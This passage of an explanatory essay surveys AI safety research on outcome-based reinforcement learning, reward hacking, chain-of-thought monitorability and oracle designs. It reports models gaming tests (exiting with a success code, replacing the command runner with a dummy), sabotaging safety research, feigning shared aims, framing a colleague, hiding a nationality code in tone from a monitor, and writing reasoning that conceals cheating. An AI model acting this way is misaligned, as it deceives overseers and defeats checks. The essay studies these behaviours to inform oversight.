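*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up another of the DeepMind experiments. In a small grid world, an agent has to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, and it can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. In data released with the original code, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9%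 of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the failure may come from stopping early. Nobody yet knows how much MONA reduces performance with a realistic overseer on a realistic task.

### The argument under Christiano's post

Which kind of training would companies choose? Habryka and Christiano disagreed about this in the comments on Christiano's post in 2023.

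Habryka expected the fastest path to be end-to-end training on complicated environments, including some similar to games that demand long-term planning. He wrote that AutoGPT "does not actually work", and that he had looked for but not found a fair example of a task where handing sub-problems to separate model calls beat a good prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose designers had shown that several parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that outsiders were building elaborate scaffolds because they couldn't train the models themselves. He thought a company like OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a simpler scaffold that mattered less.

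Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked, and probably smaller ones than training on human ratings had made. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its answers with tools would keep growing. He also expected models trained end to end to keep using steps that at least looked comprehensible. Habryka predicted that the reasoning would move inside the model, and argued that training for short replies was already pushing it there.

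### Where today's agents get their ability

Companies did choose reinforcement learning. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* dates the shift to 2024, when developers began moving a growing share of their training budgets from pre-training to later stages. By January 2026 the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attributed the major recent gains in capability to more computing power for reinforcement learning. The journalist Kantrowitz (2026) reported that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies DeepMind, Meta and Apple, involved reinforcement learning. That figure comes from a manager at a company that sells the service, but it fits what developers publish.

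The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer trained a model to repair software, search for information and use tools from more than 150 simulated services. The rewards came mostly from results that a computer could check, such as whether a database ended up in the right state. For tool use, the developer also scored whether each call was valid and had a judge assess whether the result met the user's intent. Actual training therefore combines several kinds of reward, but mainly rewards outcomes. Nvidia trained Nemotron-3-Super similarly on agent tasks, using a method that *PivotRL* (2026) describes.

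The resulting ability carries over to new scaffolds. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning alone, and it improved on five independent sets of tasks taken together. It also improved under both scaffolds it had not seen in training. The gain is hard to call "marginal" because it is in the model's weights.

It is harder to establish how much of an agent's ability comes from training and how much from its scaffold. None of the leading companies appears to have published a breakdown. The most direct measurement is from METR, which in 2024 put successive versions of GPT-4 into the same simple scaffold and gave them 195 agent tasks. The raw pre-trained model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version on about 30%. METR then worked on prompts, tools and a system for choosing between possible actions, which raised the success rate to 38%, a gain too small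 to be statistically significant.

On those figures, OpenAI's post-training added about three times as much as METR's scaffolding. But METR spent only a day or two adapting its scaffold to the raw model, which may exaggerate the effect of post-training. The post-training of 2023 was also mostly not the end-to-end kind that Habryka had in mind. METR's result doesn't refute Christiano's "marginal" guess, which explicitly excluded training on human ratings, but the later evidence does.

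An analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues of 18 models on a public leaderboard for agents is much more favorable to scaffolds. Switching scaffolds sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Overall, after adjusting for price and type of test, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. But all 18 models came from leading developers and had already been trained extensively, so comparing them can't show how much they all gained from that training. The figure also depends on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline.

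Reinforcement learning is now a main source of agents' ability, as Habryka expected, though nobody can honestly say what percentage comes from it. Christiano's forecast about reinforcement learning was wrong. Habryka was less accurate in guessing that scaffolds would hardly matter.

Christiano was right that written reasoning would become central, which matters just as much for safety. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* compares a reasoning model, apparently Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably developed from, apparently Claude Sonnet 3.6. The newer model's score climbs steadily as it writes more, and the older model scores only slightly lower than the newer one at the same length. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the newer model writing at much greater length. The same pattern appears on all three tests in the comparison.

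Reinforcement learning led models to reason more in writing, whereas Habryka had expected it to make their reasoning more internal. Even so, Christiano's explanation was incomplete. In 2023 he thought that models reasoned in writing almost entirely by copying people, but later models learned to do it at length because developers rewarded them for right answers. The text that makes agents readable is therefore a product of outcome-based training. This also undermines a premise of his original case, that nobody has to turn the goal into a number, because somebody now does this for the strongest agents.

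### The bitter lesson

Habryka's forecast resembles a more general claim by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's "bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research is that building human knowledge into a system helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually work better. A readable scaffold builds in this kind of human knowledge, since its designer decides how to divide a task and what information the parts exchange. If the lesson applies, developers will end up training the whole system at once, including the scaffold, and the parts may stop communicating in English because something else is more efficient.

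Cotton-Barratt anticipated this objection and admitted that it had some force. He replied that readable designs can use more computing power too. For example, language models could propose thousands of scaffolds that people can understand, and a search could pick the best. That might even be faster than searching every possible design, because most of those are useless. He also pointed out that evolution has kept DNA for billions of years because so much builds on it, whether or not it's the best possible molecule. If early agents communicate in English, later ones might keep using it for the same reason. If they don't, developers could insist on readability and accept some loss of efficiency, or build tools to translate whatever language the agents' parts came to use.

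He also proposed a rule that developers should not select agents for their effectiveness at goals in the outside world. Under this rule, a developer may train a model to give helpful, truthful answers to small questions, but not to get things done. In the bug-fixing session, the developer could reward the model for correctly explaining an error message, but not for passing all the tests after 40 actions. The developer could also try out scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks, but not search heavily for the best scaffold on one fixed task.

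The industry has done almost exactly what the rule forbids. Cotton-Barratt thought a norm against it might be politically achievable because goals written into a scaffold were "a pretty good substitute" for goals that come from training. The evidence suggests that scaffolds work well alongside training but replace it poorly. Companies can use both, and a company that gave up outcome-based training would fall behind on the programming tasks where it works best.

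Sutton's lesson hasn't fully come true either, because agents still use scaffolds written largely in English. But Gundlach and colleagues speculate that companies gain by training a model inside their own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to suit the model. If so, a reader can still see every instruction in the scaffold, but how the model has learned to respond to those instructions is stored in its weights.

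### When the model learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Such a change would be much worse than the cheating alone, which is a nuisance.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team taught a pre-trained model about several ways to cheat, either through hints in its prompt or through extra training on invented articles. One trick was to exit the program with a success code before any test ran. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the tricks worked. After the model had learned to cheat, the team tested it in situations unrelated to passing tests. According to Jose and Stastny's summary,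 it sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that results from narrow training.

The Anthropic team also found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

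Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Anthropic's own models and tasks, so several groups have built their own versions. Jose and Stastny, who work with the safety group Redwood Research, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so models had to cheat to pass. In five runs, models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, and inoculation brought them back to about the level of models that never cheated.

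They then tried to get the same effect before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model began to speak favourably of cheating and defended that view in debate, but its stated views were a poor guide to how further training would affect it. After reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

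Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results with four open models. All of them learned to cheat in at least some conditions, but the wider effects varied. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The worst version of the small model Olmo-7B framed a colleague in 71% of trials. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model they trained, showed little increase in misbehaviour when it learned about the tricks from its prompt.

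In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them about possible tricks. Both models came to cheat often and inventively. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. But both scored about zero on Anthropic's tests for wider misalignment, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed before the training too. The researchers think the models picked up a set of tricks rather than a general disposition.

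In all these studies, outcome-based training teaches cheating when the verifier allows it, but the results differ on whether the cheating spreads. In every clear case of spreading, researchers had told the model about the tricks beforehand, which may have led it to treat cheating as one recognisable kind of bad conduct. This is only mildly reassuring, because future models' pre-training data will include the many online articles about reward hacking.

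Inoculation has limits too. Models trained under an inoculating prompt in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated almost every time with the prompt and hardly ever without it, as intended. But Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation, according to Jose and Stastny. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. Their models learned from fixed examples rather than through reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning.

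### Is it enough to leave the reasoning alone?

Many people who accept all this still defend outcome-based training, provided the developer never rewards or penalises the chain of thought. A model that isn't penalised for writing down its plan to cheat has no reason to hide the plan, so people can read it and step in.

The condition is sensible, because a model trained against a weak monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. Farquhar and colleagues compare such training to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B behaved as the defence predicts. It would think about how to solve the problem, write something like "let's cheat", and then work out how to do it.

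Kimi K2.5 went through similar training and also cheated, but it never announced it. Nobody had penalised it for being open about cheating, so something else must have caused the omission.

Golechha and colleagues found one possible source. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier self during reinforcement learning, so that it maximises

reward − β × (distance from the original model),

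where the distance measures how far the model's choice of tokens has shifted. With β at zero, the model Olmo-32B reasoned openly about its tricks. With β at 0.02, it more often wrote that it was solving the problem honestly, and cheated anyway. The penalty doesn't grade the reasoning for honesty or anything else. But the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so changing the action and leaving the words as they were may simply have been the cheapest way to earn the reward.

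The DeepMind loan experiment supports the same conclusion. An agent summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the agent encoded the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher's identical finances as "leaving very little disposable income". A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to have been necessary, because the agent still used the code in one run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded it for mentioning nationality. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

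In both experiments, the reward determined how the models acted, but their wording still followed habits from earlier training. Not rewarding or penalising what a chain of thought says removes one reason for a model to disguise its reasoning, but it doesn't make the reasoning honest. A developer who relies on this defence would also need to check everything else that shapes the text, including penalties for length, penalties for drifting from the original model, and habits from earlier training.

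*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from around the time OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, goes further. It argues that once developers reward a model for its final answers, nobody can trust the reasoning behind them, because even logical-looking text can carry extra information that only the model can use. A commenter replied that this problem is more tractable than reading the weights of a huge model. For instance, developers could paraphrase the reasoning during training to scramble any hidden code. The commenter would also rather reach a given level of ability with a weaker model that reasons in writing than with a stronger one that doesn't need to. The author rejected the comparison, replying that the priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability.

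The commenter is more persuasive on the narrower question. Paraphrasing would probably have disrupted the loan agent's code, which depended on tone, and no comparably simple remedy exists for reasoning inside the weights. But paraphrasing would not have helped with Olmo-32B, whose reasoning was in plain English but untrue. And even when a model is completely open about what it is doing, training still rewards the behavior. Each time GPT-OSS-120B wrote "let's cheat" and the trick worked, the algorithm made both the sentence and the trick more likely.

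## Can people still read how the strongest agents reason?

It makes sense to prefer a weaker model that reasons in writing over a stronger one that doesn't need to, but only if hard reasoning appears in the text. For most models up to 2025 it largely did, because of how their networks work. The strongest models can now do a good deal more reasoning without writing it down.

### Why models write things down

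Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer does a small amount of computation on the numbers from the layer below, and can also use what that lower layer computed for earlier tokens. Results only move up the stack, so for the bottom layer to use a result from the top, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom as part of the next input.

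That limits serial reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers can take about L steps in a row without writing. If it writes n tokens along the way, the longest possible chain is about

(n + 1) × L.

A model with 100 layers must pass its work through the text at least nine times to solve a problem that takes 1,000 sequential steps. In practice it would write far more than nine tokens, because a single token carries very little information. The limit applies only to sequential steps, so a big network can still do an enormous amount of work in parallel in one pass.

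Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued from this that a hard enough task forces a transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory. They added that models also write out their reasoning when they don't need to, because training has given them the habit. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the opportunity to read this text new and fragile. Further training can change that habit, and a stronger model may not need written reasoning for a task that requires it today.

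### Readable, faithful and needed

People often confuse three questions about a chain of thought: whether a person can read it, whether it gives the real reasons for what the model does, and whether the model needs it to succeed.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes that the login test expects an error, so it will add the missing check. Researchers call such text faithful if it gives the agent's real reasons. If the agent had copied the repair from an old comment in the code and made up the explanation afterwards, the text would be readable but not faithful. If the agent could fix the bug just as well without writing anything, its written reasoning might still be true, but it wouldn't need to write it down. An agent might also depend heavily on its written reasoning but use a private shorthand that nobody else can follow.

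An overseer who doesn't trust the model should care most about whether it needs to write out its reasoning to do the task, because it can't leave out steps it needs. Even then, the model only needs to write out the calculation. It may need pages of working to repair the code without ever needing to write down why it chose one repair over another.

The faithfulness of models' written reasoning has looked poor whenever researchers have tested it with hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions, much as Turpin and colleagues had done with older models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These low rates suggest that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to learn its motives. But using a hint takes hardly any reasoning,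 so the models didn't need to write about it. The result therefore tells us less about tasks that take hours of work.

Monitorability is a broader and more practical idea than faithfulness. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An unfaithful chain of thought can still help people do this if it contains enough clues.

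### The measurements up to spring 2026

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that outcome-based training often left their reasoning hard for both people and AI monitors to follow. Except for the Claude models, they would use odd words and fragments in their reasoning and then give a clear final answer. Their reasoning also became harder to read as the questions got harder, the opposite of what an overseer would want.

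Jose then tested whether the strange passages helped the model answer. When it had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, the more readable attempts did no worse than the others. The models most likely used the illegible text but didn't need it to be illegible, so developers may be able to make the reasoning readable without losing much accuracy.

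Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a much larger study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, in December 2025. The study included 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In some tests, the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor (another model, GPT-5 Thinking) could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In others, the tasks had only a few known routes to a solution, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had taken. In the rest, the monitor had to determine whether the finished work had a certain property, such as being a reward hack.

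They scored each test by multiplying two rates:

(share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears).

A monitor that flags 90% of the reward hacks and clears 95% of the honest solutions scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25.

Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning caused no material loss of monitorability at the scale OpenAI had then reached. This was important to the debate about agents because critics had expected training for results to ruin the reasoning text. But the result covered models and training runs from 2025, and didn't show whether the same would hold for larger ones.

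In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported another reassuring result. It measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, for instance by writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this when asked probably can't do it for its own reasons either. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing but still didn't comply.

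Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's controllability score by more than 90%. OpenAI said it didn't know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low.

A third measurement is how much models can do without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability. The length of task that models could handle this way had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the length they could handle with written reasoning had grown about twice as fast, so models were increasingly relying on the text.

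As of spring 2026, Christiano's side of the argument looked fairly strong. Companies had trained their models heavily for results, but the models still did most of their difficult reasoning in text that they had little ability to manipulate.

### Astra breaks the pattern

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed that. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, where OpenAI reports its safety tests. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

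Astra also scored lower on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, though its scores on some stayed close to perfect. The scores fell partly because Astra writes less, which gives a monitor less information. Its longer reasoning is still informative. OpenAI's researchers also found that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions still work reliably. But OpenAI warns in the system card that a few more declines like this one would leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

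AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the test had got beyond about six minutes.

Going from six minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings. At the pace Ward and colleagues measured, about one doubling a year, that would be nearly three years of progress in one model. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different tasks. When the system card gave an earlier estimate of around 30 minutes, AISI also warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because OpenAI doesn't offer a public version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. Even if the true figure were half as large, it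 would still be more than three times the previous best.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers. Every transformer does some of it as those numbers pass through its layers, and a designer can let it do more. One method is recurrent depth, in which the numbers pass through the same block of layers several times before the model chooses its next token.

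Take the 100-layer model again, and suppose its designers send the numbers through 20 of the layers four times. The number of steps available before the model has to write is now

80 + (4 × 20) = 160.

The model has no more weights than before, but the 1,000-step problem needs to pass through the text only six times instead of nine. More loops would reduce that number further.

A more radical design drops the text altogether. Hao and colleagues at Meta showed in 2024 that a model can feed the numbers from its top layer back in at the bottom, in place of a token. Such a model can reason for any number of steps without writing a word. People often call its internal language "neuralese", and use the same word loosely for recurrent depth. But a recurrent-depth model with a fixed number of loops still has to write to get through a long enough problem.

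The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* was the first to report, in September 2026, that Astra used recurrent depth. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

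OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he and his colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Only part of the network uses it. Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report on this.

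Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If a leading company saves money by using a few loops, its competitors have a reason to use more. The precedent is the stronger worry because Astra appears to use few loops, but nothing in the technique stops a company from adding more with each new model.

Days later, in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki conceded that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". By then, the question was how much of the decline came from the architecture and how much from other causes.

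### Why late 2026 looks different from 2025

Two months after the Astra dispute, OpenAI published a fuller account, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied what increases a model's ability to work without written reasoning and its control over the reasoning it does write, treating both as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. They found different causes for each, and expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

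The ability to work without writing rises as the pre-trained model gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity, and researchers generally plot its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ given all earlier tokens).

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value is better. A better predictor might do more reasoning without writing it down, because pre-training rewards unwritten reasoning wherever authors skip steps. For example, when a textbook prints a problem followed directly by its answer, a model can predict that answer well only if it solves the problem in a single pass.

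draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated. And perplexity has been falling unusually fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. The tests of 2025 therefore came before most of this improvement.

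Wang and colleagues confirm that some architecture changes also help models work without writing out their reasoning. But OpenAI thinks this effect was small in Astra's case, and attributes the decline mainly to a jump in intelligence.

Better prediction doesn't obviously explain why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control, whereas the March study found that reinforcement learning reduced it. The two results may be compatible, because the March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, while a company trains its main models on a wide mix of tasks, many of which involve following detailed instructions. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference.

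*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't fully explain the decline. The decline was much larger than earlier trends implied, and it was concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions. The essay suggests that another cause may be the training data, which now contains many discussions of how AI companies read their models' reasoning. These suspicions are reasonable, but they rest on one model.

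Some of the contrast also comes from a change in what the studies measured. In 2025, OpenAI mostly measured how much a monitor could learn from what models chose to write. The later studies put more weight on what models can do without writing. But Astra also did worse on the 2025 tests, so the decline is real.

AISI reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave the content out, and they have no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming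 harder to monitor* (2026) covers several companies' models, which makes it harder to dismiss Astra as an exception.

For the argument about agents, the cause of the loss in readable reasoning matters as much as its size. Habryka expected training for results to hide models' reasoning, but much of the recent loss seems to come from better pre-training, which both he and Christiano took for granted. A developer could give up outcome-based training entirely and still end up with a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning. Making pre-training more efficient therefore probably adds to the problem, while improving a scaffold doesn't, at least directly.

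### Keeping the reasoning readable

The simplest precaution is not to reward or penalise what the model writes in its reasoning. Google tested what happens when training does put pressure on the reasoning, in a small run that wasn't part of any product. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't an input to the reward, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

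Companies don't always manage to follow this rule. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid the practice. Avoiding it also doesn't help if a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

A developer can also use more computing power to make a model's reasoning easier to read. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor. Christiano recommended something close to this in 2023. The smaller model costs more to run, but a company can at least measure that cost. It is harder to accept when customers are already complaining about their bills, and such complaints were part of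 why recurrent depth was appealing. Guan and colleagues also had some success with a simpler method, asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read its reasoning about them.

Researchers have also tried to train readability back in. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from a quantity called conditional mutual information,

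I(reasoning; output | prompt),

which measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does. If it is zero, reading the reasoning is a waste of time. A positive value isn't enough, because the monitor may be unable to use the information, as with the code in the tone of DeepMind's loan agent.

The researchers tried two remedies. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its reasoning correctly identifies what the output is like, which requires examples with known answers. The other doesn't need those examples and rewards the model directly for raising the mutual information. Both made monitors substantially more accurate in several environments, and both kept the reasoning from degenerating even when the model was trained against a monitor. So training can restore readability, at least in experiments of this size.

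These methods require computation and labelled examples. A less obvious drawback is that they grade the reasoning, which OpenAI and others try not to do. A model that learns to satisfy one monitor may be less informative to a different one, and its reasoning stops being independent evidence about how the training went. Training can also make a model write out reasoning that it no longer needs to write. If Astra can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down, a developer can train it to write out a solution, but can't be sure that the written solution is the one it used.

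Asking a model to make its reasoning easier to monitor doesn't seem to work. When OpenAI tried this with Astra, monitors caught no more of its reward hacking than before. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) treats training for oversight as a fallback still at an early stage, and the experts interviewed for the paper were split on latent reasoning. OpenAI is also looking into training for oversight, along with ways to reverse the rise in controllability and to monitor a model's internal numbers directly.

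Better reporting would help people see how fast written reasoning is losing its value. OpenAI began to include controllability in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April 2026 it released most of its monitorability tests and the code for scoring them (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning. Perplexity is known before post-training begins, so a company that knew this relationship could estimate how much a new model will be able to do without written reasoning before the company spends anything on turning it into an agent.

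Limiting architecture is the most direct proposal, and the hardest for one company to adopt alone. A developer that gives up recurrent depth spends more on each answer, while its competitors keep the savings and opaque models spread anyway. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore calls for binding rules if voluntary restraint fails. Such rules would have to specify how much computation a model may do between written tokens, which a regulator could check from the design. They couldn't stop models from learning to do more reasoning in each pass through ordinary pre-training.

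## Would AI that only answers questions be safer than agents?

If people can't count on reading how agents reason, developers could avoid building agents and instead build an oracle, which only answers questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued for readable language agents, but thought that not building agents might be even safer. In the bug-fixing example, an oracle would explain what was wrong with the code and suggest a repair, and an engineer would decide whether to make it.

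### Answers without actions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, if it were far more intelligent than people. They worried that such a system could steer the future toward flawed goals. Limiting it to answers removes most of the ways it could do this. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

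Nick Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the book, he thought an oracle could be either a rational agent that can act only by answering or a tool with no goals at all. The agent could still choose its answers for their effects, so its owners would have to guard against it. A calculator, which is a superhuman oracle for arithmetic, is a tool and requires no such precautions.

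*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, didn't recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, argued that even very general AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere.

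Karnofsky argued that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can therefore choose to build a tool, which is safer. Karnofsky allowed that this separation might not be possible for some kinds of AI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind. Today's large neural networks look more like that exception than like software such as Google Maps, because no programmer wrote their steps.

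*Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, summarises the reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity, that a safe tool is hard to specify formally. "Summarise the calculation for the user" is easy to say in English but hard to specify, because a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations, and something has to decide which parts the user sees. If designers score explanations by whether users accept them, the program will favour explanations that persuade.

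*Superintelligence 16* suggests avoiding some of this by having the tool search for a good plan rather than for words that would lead the user to do something good. A plan that works well but sounds awful then scores higher than a worse plan that sounds appealing. The user might still miss some perverse consequence of the plan, but the search won't have selected the plan because it hides that consequence.

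Readable reasoning gives the user something to check. People can verify some answers without it, for instance by multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are factors of a third. But someone who asks whether a new drug is safe can't confirm a bare "yes" without a trial. If the AI gives its argument, a chemist can examine each claim and reject the answer when a step fails. Starting with questions whose answers are perfectly checkable is safer, but those questions may not be enough. Arbital's *Oracle* considers a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and can't find a way to use it "to save the world".

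### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

The most developed modern version of the idea is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, are working on. It is meant to understand the world as a scientist would, without preferring one outcome over another.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break agency into three qualities, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes and favouring behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Without affordances, even a very intelligent system with strong goals can't affect the world. A system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them one way rather than another. LawZero wants to maximise intelligence while keeping affordances and goal-directedness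 low.

The core of the design is a Predictor, which receives a question and returns a probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define its target as

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. P₀ is the prior, which gives probabilities before any observations and favours simpler explanations. Pₙ is the posterior, which comes from updating the prior on Dₙ using the laws of probability. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. The training loss is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question.

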